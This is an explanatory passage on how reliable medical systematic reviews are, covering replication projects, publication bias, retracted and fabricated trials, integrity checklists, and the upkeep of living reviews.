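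A specification curve shows how much reviewers' choices could have changed the result. It doesn't show how they made those choices or which analysis is right. Flaws that all the studies share will affect every point on the curve, and averaging the points doesn't help much. Sarafoglou and Pawel (2025) warn that results from one dataset are not independent, so pooling them in an ordinary meta-analysis makes the answer look too certain. If an analyst treated 64 equally precise results as independent, the standard error would shrink to an eighth of a single result's, even though the number of patients hadn't changed.

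Someone also has to choose the specifications, and Palpacuer and colleagues admit that their list was subjective. *Null and Void?* recommends specification curves for meta-analysis, but warns that running every plausible model may be unrealistic for reviews with many outcomes. An analyst could avoid this judgement by pooling every possible subset of the studies, but for the 60 alcohol trials that would take more than a million trillion meta-analyses.

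### REPRISE: repeating published reviews

These exercises show what reviewers could do. The REPRISE project, led from Monash University in Australia, tested what happens when other people repeat published reviews. It drew on a random sample of 300 reviews with meta-analyses from November 2020.

One part of the project checked the calculations. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, took the first meta-analysis in each of 296 reviews. They counted 175 as reproducible without recalculating them, because the reviewers had used Cochrane's software, which prints the data and method beside the results. They tried to recalculate the other 121 from the reviewers' own data. In 104, both the estimate and the width of its confidence interval came out within 10% of the original. Seven fell outside that range, and ten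 lacked usable data. No recalculation changed a result's direction or its statistical significance.

Arithmetic is therefore rarely the problem. But Nguyen and colleagues did not check the reviewers' data against the original studies, so they would have missed any number the reviewers misread.

The other part of the project repeated more of the work. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, could use only ten of the 300 reviews. A review qualified only if its authors reported every search in full, with the number of records it found, and gave the data for each study in the first meta-analysis, which could include no more than ten studies. The topics included methadone, laser therapy and the surgical removal of lymph nodes.

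Two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, independently reran the searches with the original date limits. Two experienced reviewers then read the full-text articles, decided which were eligible, extracted the data and pooled them. At first, none of the four could see the original results. Afterwards the team compared the two versions and looked for the cause of each difference.

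| Step | What the team compared | Differences from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 43 database searches | Record counts differed by more than 10% in 25 searches for one specialist and 21 for the other |
| Selection | 185 full-text articles | 13 decisions |
| Data extraction | 40 articles | 27 discrepancies, 9 of them trivial differences between software |
| Pooling, before seeing the original results | 10 meta-analyses | 8 differed by more than 10%, and 1 of them in statistical significance |
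| Pooling, after tracing the differences | 10 meta-analyses | 5 differed by more than 10%, none in direction or significance |

The search results fit those of a 2024 study, cited by Hamilton and colleagues, in which Rethlefsen and colleagues repeated 88 searches and got a similar number of records in 47% of them. The likely causes of the differences in REPRISE included errors in the search commands, limits the reviewers had not reported, and different default settings on the websites they used. Even the two specialists' results differed by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches.

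Searches that return different numbers of records may still find the same relevant studies. REPRISE couldn't test this, because the people who repeated the meta-analyses used only articles that the original reviewers had included or listed as excluded. A new trial found by a rerun search would not have entered the calculation. The reassuring results for the pooled estimates are therefore not evidence about the effect of unreliable searches.

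Agreement on selection was high, with a kappa of 0.82. Four of the 13 disagreements arose because the reviews had described their criteria incompletely or ambiguously, and four because the project's coordinator had passed on incomplete or incorrect criteria. Three were the replicators' mistakes, and two remained unexplained. During extraction, seven discrepancies came from reading numbers off graphs, and another seven arose because the review did not explain how its authors had chosen between several results in the same article. Only three were clear errors by the original reviewers, such as counting participants twice.

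Some of the differences of more than 10% between pooled results may be trivial, because the team compared ratios on a logarithmic scale, where a change in risk ratio from 0.98 to 0.97 counts as about 50%. The one change in statistical significance came from a study that was misjudged after the coordinator did not mention a limit on the length of follow-up. The change disappeared once the team corrected the mistake.

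The final count of no important changes is still less certain than it looks. With only ten reviews, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. It also depended on how the team handled estimated data. One pooled effect stopped being significant when the team left out some results it had estimated from survival graphs, and another changed direction when it added a study whose averages it had to estimate from medians. With both decisions reversed, two of the ten results would have differed in an important way. Hamilton and colleagues also counted only changes in direction or significance, so a benefit could have halved without being counted, although they report that the changes were mostly minor.

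The ten reviews were unusually well reported, and the replicators were experts, so ordinary reviews would probably be harder to repeat. The replicators also had to answer the original question with much the same methods. This tests whether a second team can repeat a review's methods, but not whether it would have chosen them itself. Short (2026), in *Multicurious*, reports that in other fields, teams free to analyse the same dataset as they liked have reached different results through defensible choices rather than mistakes.

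The original, more ambitious plan in *The REPRISE project* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) was for one team to repeat each of 30 reviews and for 15 teams to repeat each of two more. The 15-team comparisons would have shown how much results vary across many teams.

### Errors in the data

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Ford and colleagues rechecked eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones. There were also 80 errors in the extracted data. After Ford's team corrected these mistakes, the pooled estimate moved by at least 10% in five of 16 meta-analyses, and four gained or lost statistical significance. Some of the corrections may be matters of opinion, since another team could disagree about which trials were eligible.

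In a much larger study, Xu and colleagues checked 201 reviews of side effects and found errors in 17% of 10,386 entries. By REPRISE's definitions, 42% of the meta-analyses they rechecked would count as not fully replicable, but fewer than 10% as different in an important way. Careless errors, like randomly missed studies, tend to cancel out, and many affect studies with little weight.

### When the reviewer has a stake

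The dispute over the alcohol drugs nalmefene and naltrexone began with two meta-analyses. One, funded by Lundbeck, the manufacturer of nalmefene, found nalmefene better. It used subgroups of patients from the nalmefene trials but all the patients from the naltrexone trials. The other, by Palpacuer's team, used all the patients for both drugs and found no significant difference. If the subgroups contained heavier drinkers, who had more room to improve, the Lundbeck-funded comparison was unfair to naltrexone.

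The 9,216 analyses do not include this choice, because the team could not get matching subgroup data from the naltrexone trials. Even a very long list of specifications can omit the decision that caused a dispute. Palpacuer's team was not neutral, because it was defending its own earlier result, but it registered its plan in advance and shared its data and code.

Showing that funding generally affects reviews takes more than one disagreement. Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche matched Cochrane reviews with other reviews of the same two drugs. All seven industry-supported reviews that reached a conclusion recommended the experimental drug without reservations, and none of the matching Cochrane reviews did. Yet the estimated effects were similar on average. In this small sample, the bias lay mainly in how reviewers described their results, and neither a recalculation nor a specification curve would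 detect that bias.

Sponsors can also decide which reviews are published, so publication bias can affect reviews as well as trials. Palpacuer and colleagues note that drug companies often pay contractors for network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, and that most of these are neither registered in advance nor published. Contractors who did not plan to publish most often cited a veto by the company.

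### Can readers find out why two reviews disagree?

Defenders of systematic reviews can accept all this and still argue that explicit methods make disagreements easier to resolve. If two systematic reviewers disagree, readers should be able to trace the difference to a particular choice and decide who was right, whereas they can only guess why two experts working from memory disagree.

A project at Yale University provides a good test. Surgeons use a protein called rhBMP-2 to help vertebrae fuse after spinal surgery. In 2011, after a controversy over the protein's harms, including a possible risk of cancer, its manufacturer, Medtronic, agreed to hand over the patient data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants. Yale gave the data to two leading review centres, at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University. The teams had the same aims, data and funding, and neither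 knew what the other was doing. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) compared the results in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*.

York pooled all the types of operation after finding no evidence that the effect varied between them, and concluded that the protein made fusion more likely (risk ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.25). Oregon analysed each type separately, because the operations and their risks differ, and found no consistent difference. Its risk ratios were 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for operations from the front and 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) for one type from the back. Splitting the trials left fewer patients in each analysis, which widened the intervals.

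This explanation is only partly right. Combining Oregon's two published ratios with the usual weights gives about 1.10, and the interval, 0.97 to 1.25, still just includes no effect. York also had patient data from an extra trial that Medtronic had not funded, and the teams used different statistical models. These choices probably account for the rest of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

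The disagreement about cancer is easier to trace, because Oregon reported a risk ratio of 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) at 24 months and York did not report that time point. Anyone who read only York's paper would have missed the most alarming result. At 48 months, the two teams' estimates were 1.82 and 1.98, and neither was significant. Readers might have overlooked this longer-term uncertainty if they saw only Oregon's headline figure. Both teams warned that the evidence on cancer was unclear.

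The two teams' overall advice was similar but not the same. The York team described a small improvement in fusion and pain that might come with more early pain and possibly more cancers. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage and possible serious harms. Low and colleagues, who included a member of each team, disagreed about how much these differences mattered. Even when readers can find the cause of a disagreement, they may not be able to tell which team made the better choice.

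Disagreements between reviews are often hard to investigate because the data are unavailable. Nguyen and colleagues asked 118 authors for their data or code, and only 22 supplied any. In *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021) repeated part of a review of omega-3 supplements for kidney disease, using a random quarter of the records from their own search. The data they extracted for the main meta-analyses matched the original exactly. But they included four articles that the original reviewers had not and rejected four that the original reviewers had included, and they could not explain any of these eight disagreements.

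## What can even a perfect search not correct?

Suppose a company runs ten equal-sized trials of a migraine drug. The drug prevents two headache days a month in five of them and makes no difference in the other five, so the average benefit is one day a month. The company publishes all five favourable trials but only one of the others. A reviewer who includes every published trial will calculate a benefit of 1.67 days, and other careful teams could repeat the review and get the same wrong answer.

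The safeguards in a systematic review limit the reviewer's own choices. They do much less to correct for earlier choices by researchers, companies and journal editors, or for trials with false data.

### Antidepressant trials that only the regulator saw

To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of trials that doesn't depend on publication. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one, because drug companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the main counts:

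| FDA's verdict | Trials | Positive in print | Not positive in print | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, so the benefit in the FDA's data was about three-quarters of the published benefit.

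Even when every trial has published results, some articles may report their analyses selectively and inflate the effect. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that this happened with fluoxetine. All the fluoxetine trials had published results, yet the effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. A reviewer who found every article would still have copied the inflated figures.

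*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments: the case of depression* added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. Journals had published 52 of the 53 positive trials and 25 of the 52 negative ones. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. Another five had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. Subtracting the earlier counts suggests that journals published 11 of 16 negative trials of the newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 for the older ones. That would be an improvement, though the two studies did not classify every trial in the same way.

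### Tamiflu and the regulators' files

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of oseltamivir, an antiviral drug sold as Tamiflu. Health agencies said it would reduce complications and hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of these claims to one 2003 meta-analysis that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications.

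Doshi and his co-authors were updating a Cochrane review of the drug and decided to work from clinical study reports instead of journal articles. Companies write these reports for regulators. Each runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and includes the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables.

In December 2009 Roche promised full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It supplied about 3,200 pages and gave several reasons for withholding the rest. One was that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have required them to keep even the agreement secret. In 2011 Roche told them that they already had all the detail they needed. This account comes from the reviewers, who were one side of the dispute, but it quotes Roche's letters at length.

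The reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the European regulator through a freedom of information request. They learned of serious adverse events in trials whose published papers had not reported any. Even the regulator lacked full reports for at least 15 trials, because Roche had not provided them.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on 107 clinical study reports. In adults, oseltamivir cut the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and made nausea more common by about 4 percentage points and vomiting by about 5.

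The result for admissions is less decisive than it sounds, because the confidence interval was compatible with a change of almost one percentage point in either direction. If 2% of untreated patients needed hospital care, a fall of that size would prevent more than a third of admissions. Jefferson and colleagues also concluded that the trials could not settle whether the drug prevents complications such as pneumonia, because none had defined these complications. The regulators' files removed the support for a strong claim, but they could not supply outcomes that the trials had never measured properly. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) reports that European countries still generally recommended such drugs for patients in hospital with severe influenza.

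### Funnel plots and selection models

Few reviewers can spend years obtaining regulators' files, so most look for signs of missing studies in the published results, usually with a funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical one. Large studies cluster near the top, close to the pooled estimate, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots should form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have not published small studies with disappointing results, one bottom corner will be empty. A method called trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies to that corner until the plot is symmetrical.

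An empty corner in a funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. For example, small trials may recruit sicker patients who have more to gain from treatment. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) warn in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* that real differences between studies can create the same pattern as publication bias.

A symmetrical funnel plot is weak evidence that no studies are missing. The published antidepressant trials showed no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, although results from 23 of the 74 trials were missing. Asymmetry was hard to judge because there were only about six trials per drug on average. A funnel plot also reveals missing studies only if small studies are more likely to be missing than large ones.

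In a selection model, the analyst explicitly assumes how a study's result affects its chance of publication. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version. If significant favourable results are five times as likely as other results to be published, the analyst gives each published study with another result five times the weight to compensate. In the migraine example, counting the one disappointing published trial five times brings the average benefit back to the correct value of 1 day.

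The correction works in that example only because its assumptions are true. An analyst who assumed a ratio of two would get 1.43 days instead of 1. If the four hidden trials had found an extra headache day a month instead of no difference, the true average would be 0.6 days, but the correction would still give 1, because it relies on the published trial being typical of the hidden ones. And if the company had published none of the disappointing trials, there would be none to reweight, so the estimate would be 2 days whatever ratio the analyst assumed.

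Analysts can try to estimate the ratio from the published studies, but they often have very few. The median medical meta-analysis examined by Bartoš and colleagues included five studies. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) proposes using trial registries as well. A registry can show that a trial is missing and how large it was meant to be, but not the trial's results.

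Bartoš and colleagues applied a combination of such methods to more than 68,000 meta-analyses. In medicine, where nearly all the meta-analyses came from Cochrane reviews, the median probability of an effect fell from 38% to 30% after correction. In psychology it fell from 99% to 56%, and in economics from 99.9% to 30%. Assuming the effects were real, the average medical estimate was 1.6 times the corrected one. These figures are useful for comparing fields, but they depend on the methods' assumptions.

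### When large replications disagree

Large replications give a more direct test. In psychology, many laboratories sometimes repeat the same experiment under a plan registered in advance and publish the result whatever it is. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared replications of this kind with meta-analyses on 15 topics. The two differed significantly on 12 of them, and the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average. Three methods of correcting for bias, including trim-and-fill and a selection model, did little to reduce the difference. In medicine, by contrast, Kastrati's comparison with mega-trials found that earlier small trials exaggerated benefits only modestly.

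Lewis and colleagues replied that the corrections might have worked and the two methods might be measuring different effects. In a worst-case analysis of 13 of the meta-analyses, they discarded every significant result in the expected direction and pooled the rest. This cut the average effect from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the estimate was still larger than the replication's, so a simple preference for publishing significant results could not explain the whole gap.

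One example is an experiment in which people imagine meeting a member of another social group, which is supposed to make them more willing to do so in real life. In the original study, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites also chose Muslims as the group, although the sites were spread over nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. Earlier researchers had chosen groups to suit local conditions, which may have produced larger effects.

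This explanation is plausible, but Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing. The worst-case analysis also assumes that the published non-significant results are representative of all non-significant results. If researchers held back the most disappointing ones, or adjusted their analyses until a result was nearly significant, even the worst-case estimate would be too high. Learning that an effect appears mainly where researchers have tailored the experiment also does little to reassure a reviewer who wants to know whether the effect holds in general.

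Some corrections have done better. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) applied a selection model to individual psychology studies, and its adjusted estimates were fairly close to the replication results where the original evidence was weak, though less so where it was strong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, suggest that Kvarven's corrections failed because each estimated the severity of the bias from the same few studies it was correcting. They instead assume a severity, which analysts can base on evidence from many other meta-analyses. When bias was strong in their simulations, uncorrected forecasts were too high for over 70% of replications, compared with under 55% for corrected forecasts and an ideal of 50%. But the corrected forecasts used the true severity of the bias, which analysts would not know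 in practice.

### Ivermectin and retracted trials

A complete search can also bring unreliable trials into a review. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several systematic reviews suggested that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, greatly reduced deaths. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this result was based on potentially problematic trials, and that later high-quality evidence appears to show a modest benefit or none.

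Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, rechecked one of these reviews, which had itself attributed the apparent benefit to biased trials. Its 12 trials gave a risk ratio for death of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.88), or half the risk with ivermectin. Only one trial passed the team's integrity checks. Its ratio was 0.33, with an interval from 0.01 to 8.05, which is compatible with almost no deaths or with eight times as many. Removing the other 11 trials left hardly any evidence that ivermectin works or that it fails, and doctors had to wait for better trials.

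One bad trial can change a pooled result. In a comparison of two fertility drugs, four trials together found 0.40 fewer developing egg follicles with letrozole than with clomiphene, a difference that chance could explain. After one trial was retracted, the other three together showed 0.20 more follicles with letrozole, with a narrow confidence interval (0.17 to 0.23).

In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. They reran 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4%, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Reviews with badly affected results had contributed to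 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents.

These are percentages of meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, not of all meta-analyses. They also don't isolate the effect of false data, because removing any trial can change a result, especially when there are few others. As a rough comparison, removing trials retracted for reasons unrelated to their data changed the direction of the result in 8.0% of cases, against 8.5% for trials with data problems. Much of the instability may therefore come from small meta-analyses rather than anything specific to bad trials. Xu and colleagues also appear to count a meta-analysis as changed when all its trials had been retracted, which was true of 5%.

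Retraction is a slow and incomplete safeguard. Half of the trials took more than 21 months to retract, and some took many years. Yet 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their included trials had been retracted, so their authors could have caught the problem by checking. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

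Some of the retracted trials came from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship of them. The VITALITY list attributes 172 trials to paper mills, 13% of the total and 19% of those published since 2011. The true number is probably higher, since the list contains only trials that someone has investigated and a journal has retracted. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a check of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* in which 26% were problematic, though many submitted papers are never published.

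### Deciding which trials to believe

Ordinary risk-of-bias ratings, which depend on what trialists report, don't catch trials that fail integrity checks. In Weibel's sample, 38% of the trials that passed the checks were rated at low risk of bias, as were 30% of those that failed.

Wilkinson and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR to fill this gap. It has 21 checks in four groups, which cover retractions and other notices, the conduct of the trial, the text and figures, and the results. Some checks are simple arithmetic. If 20 patients each report a whole number of headache days, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Others require judgement, such as whether a team could have recruited so many patients so quickly.

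Two reviewers should apply the checks independently, before they assess risk of bias, and then agree on a rating by judgment rather than by formula. They should exclude trials that raise "serious concerns", and run the analysis with and without those that raise "some concerns". The tool does not test for fraud, because an honest mistake can make a trial just as unreliable. In user testing, the checks took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

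People who fabricate trials can also read the checklist. Wilkinson and colleagues expect it to deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, but say it is unclear whether people could use large language models to fabricate trials that pass the checklist.

The larger problem is that excluding suspect trials gives reviewers back some of the discretion that a systematic review is supposed to remove. Weibel and colleagues applied an older checklist to 206 COVID-19 trials, and only 57 passed. They excluded 59, of which 51 had been registered late or not at all and eight had been retracted. Another 79 remained unresolved, mostly because it was unclear whether an ethics committee had approved them. The median number of trials in a meta-analysis fell from seven to two. The direction of the effect rarely changed, but the interpretation changed in nine of 20 meta-analyses, usually because the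 result became less certain.

Many of the trials that failed the check may be sound. Late registration doesn't show that a result is false, as Weibel and colleagues stress, and a strict registration rule would exclude most trials from before registration became normal, including those of streptokinase. The team sent trial authors 165 queries and received 35 replies, which resolved 28 of the doubtful cases. Some other cases may have remained unresolved only because the trial authors didn't reply.

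Reviewers also disagree about which trials to distrust. Weibel's first two assessors had a kappa of 0.50 overall, but only 0.12 on whether the results were plausible. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* calls its own pass mark on a trustworthiness checklist "arbitrary". *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, by another team, applied the same checklist to 14 trials whose raw data had not been shared, and all 14 failed. It applied a different check to eight trials whose data had been shared, and seven passed.

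Hiding a trial's results from assessors can protect risk-of-bias ratings from prejudice, but it is impossible with INSPECT-SR because assessors must judge whether the estimated treatment effect is believable. A reviewer who thinks a drug is useless will find a large benefit hard to believe. Reviewers can limit this prejudice by setting the pass mark in the protocol, running the arithmetic checks on every trial, and publishing the pooled result both with and without the trials they rejected.

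## How quickly do reviews go out of date, and do living reviews help?

A review of sound trials can still mislead people who read it years later. Suppose a team runs its last search for trials of a migraine drug in January 2020 and publishes a review recommending the drug in September 2021, when the search is already 20 months old. The conclusion holds for two and a half years, until a large trial finds in March 2024 that the drug damages the liver. The team doesn't update the review until 2029, so readers get bad advice for about five years.

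### How old the search is at publication

The *Cochrane Handbook* chapter *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) says that Cochrane reviewers should search within the 12 months before publication. Reviewers elsewhere often take longer. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* found a median of 20 months between the latest search and publication. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* (Pan, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found the same median in 186 reviews, with a range from two months to seven years. It also states that more than half of the gaps exceeded two years, which is impossible if the median was 20 months. *The global economic burden of schizophrenia* (2026) reports an average gap of 1.73 years for 26 reviews on that subject.

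A whole review takes longer than the stretch from search to publication, because reviewers write the protocol before they search. Pan and colleagues cite a median of two years from protocol to publication for Cochrane reviews that appeared between 1995 and 2019. For Campbell reviews, they give 21 months in one place and 2.4 years in another.

### How long a conclusion lasts

The best-known estimate comes from Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*. They took 100 reviews of randomised trials, published between 1995 and 2005, from a digest of research for doctors. They then measured how long each review lasted before new evidence signalled that it needed updating, using the methods medical researchers use to analyse patients' survival.

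For the numerical signals, the team added new trials to each meta-analysis and checked whether the result for a primary outcome or for deaths had gained or lost statistical significance, or whether the effect had changed by at least half. A reduction in deaths that shrank from 30% to 10% would count as a signal. According to *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007), a shift from p = 0.041 to p = 0.059 would not, because both results are borderline.

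Other signals came from the wording of major new trials, later meta-analyses, guidelines and textbooks. The team placed each verdict on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective". A move of one point counted as a major change. A move of two points could invalidate the review's advice, as could evidence of serious harm or of a clearly better treatment.

Signals appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median survival was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 23% of the reviews had a signal within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% by the day they came out. Within one year of the last search, 4% had a signal, and within two years, 11% did. This gives some support to Cochrane's 12-month limit. If a team publishes 20 months after its search, the chance that its conclusion is already out of date is up to about one in ten.

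A signal doesn't mean the original review was wrong. If a better drug arrives, the old review's estimate for the old drug may still be correct, though a doctor should no longer act on it. The team also made its judgements without specialists in each subject. Conclusions seem to change less often than signals appear. In a sample of 254 updated Cochrane reviews, 23 (9%) reached a different conclusion.

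A fixed timetable for updates suits few topics. Reviews on heart disease showed signals that they needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, and reviews whose original trials disagreed showed them at about twice the rate of the rest. If every team in the sample had updated its review after two years, 77% would have found no signal, and the 15% whose reviews had a signal within the first year would have updated too late.

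### How long readers wait for an update

Most teams do not update their reviews. Hoffmeyer, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years*, examined all 7,931 reviews in Cochrane's database in August 2020. Of those first published before March 2015, 88% (about 3,800 reviews, or nearly half of the database) had been inactive for at least five and a half years. Teams had never updated 89% of these inactive reviews.

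Some of these reviews are probably still right, because researchers have stopped running trials on their questions. Readers can't easily tell these reviews from abandoned ones, so Cumpston and Flemyng advise teams to publish an update even when a new search finds nothing to include.

An update can take as much work as the original review. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a team that repeated its search for animal studies of nerve pain after three years and had 11,000 new publications to screen.

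### How a living review works

In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott and colleagues (2014) argued that small improvements to ordinary updating would not solve the problem. They proposed online reviews that teams would update as new research appeared.

Continual updating is expensive, so a team needs a good reason to start a living review. Under Cochrane's criteria, the question should matter to decision makers, the existing evidence should be uncertain, and new studies should be likely to appear and affect the answer. A review of a drug that many trials have already shown to work would not qualify, because the evidence is no longer uncertain, even if researchers were still publishing trials of it every month.

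*Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, the protocol for a living review that began in April 2020, shows how the work can be organised. Every week, two investigators independently screened new search results and added relevant trials, published or not. Under the protocol, they would rerun the meta-analyses continuously, and a steering committee would decide whether the new evidence justified publishing. The committee would also discuss each month whether weekly searches were still necessary.

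Reviews need fewer searches in subjects where research moves slowly. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2025) planned to search every three months, and to drop databases that had contributed nothing unique to the first search. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, a review of a new class of drugs, planned to check for evidence every three months but to update only if it was likely to make a substantial difference. Otherwise the team would work on other living reviews in the same project.

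Readers also need to know which version of a review they have and what has changed. The journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published short "update alerts" when new studies left a review's conclusions unchanged and "major updates" when the studies changed them. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) recommend this model in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*. A review of masks for preventing COVID-19 had reached its eighth alert by 2022 and ended with a major update in 2023.

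Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, advise teams to state in the protocol when they will stop updating the review. An obvious time to stop is when one of the reasons for starting no longer holds, for example because the evidence has become conclusive or doctors have stopped using the treatment. Murad and colleagues, in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, note that nobody can update a review indefinitely and that guidance on when to stop has been unclear.

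### How many stayed alive

Many living reviews stop being updated without any announcement. In June 2023, De Silva and colleagues checked all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four more than once. Twenty of the 25 were still labelled "living", but seven of those had gone more than a year without a new version.

The auditors compared 16 reviews of treatment or prevention with a list of trials that an Australian guideline team kept up to date. They found 241 trials that seemed relevant. The reviews had dealt with 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment, which left 119 missing. The median review included five studies and lacked six. The auditors left out retracted trials and those with data under suspicion, but they did not fully check whether the rest were eligible, so some of the 119 might not have qualified.

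Authors told the auditors that their searches were old but their conclusions still held. They may be right, but of the 12 reviews that were updated, six reported that their conclusions had changed and only two that they had not. Teams may have been more likely to update when they expected a change, so the share whose conclusions would change could be lower among the reviews that were not updated. Readers usually could not check for themselves, because only one of the 20 reviews, on the antiviral drug Paxlovid, had a public spreadsheet of studies found after publication.

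Other audits found even fewer updates. Heron and colleagues counted 97 living reviews on COVID-19 up to November 2022, of which 34 (35%) had been updated at least once. De Silva and colleagues cite a study of 213 living reviews on all subjects, in which 38% had been updated. These counts include new reviews that may not have been due for an update yet. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* proposes a fairer test, which treats a review as no longer living once three times its planned interval has passed without an update, so a team that promised updates every four months would have a year to publish one.

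The auditors asked six authors, who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews, why updates stopped. Funding ran out, and doctors on the teams went back to their normal work as the emergency faded. Screening was a burden, especially for reviews of diagnostic tests, where weak studies appeared faster than good ones. One team retired its review because the same mistakes kept recurring in new studies, which added nothing.

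Cochrane's own editors were another cause of delay. Among versions with known dates, 18 of the 19 submitted before October 2021 appeared within three months. None of the 13 submitted later appeared that quickly, and ten took more than six months. One author complained that a review was "out of date again" by the time it was published. Two of the three auditors had helped to develop Cochrane's guidance on living reviews, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

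Some teams perhaps should not have started a living review. In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues (2026) assessed 23 living reviews from Cochrane and 23 from elsewhere. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three criteria for needing to be living, and none of the non-Cochrane reviews did. Clinical guidelines had cited only ten of the 46. The assessors relied on what the review teams wrote, so a team that had good reasons but did not state them would have failed.

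A well-staffed team can keep a living review going. In *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024) describe 30 rounds of searching and three full updates for a Cochrane review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. Between updates, the team lists new studies in the review's public version history.

### The price of looking often

Frequent updates raise the same problem as the cumulative meta-analysis of the streptokinase trials, because each new test is another chance of a false positive. For a drug that does nothing, tested at the usual 5% level, the risk of at least one false positive grows from about 19% after ten equal additions of data to 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. A search that finds no new trials adds no risk, because the data stay the same. The danger is greatest when a team publishes only if its conclusion changes,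 since a chance result that crosses the significance threshold would prompt an update.

Trial Sequential Analysis, which the COVID-19 protocol included, deals with this by making early tests stricter. The analyst calculates how many patients a single conclusive trial would need, and adds more if the effect seems to vary between trials. The threshold for significance depends on how much of that total the review has reached. One common rule with four equally spaced tests keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.00005 at a quarter of the total, 0.004 at half, 0.019 at three-quarters and 0.043 at the end.

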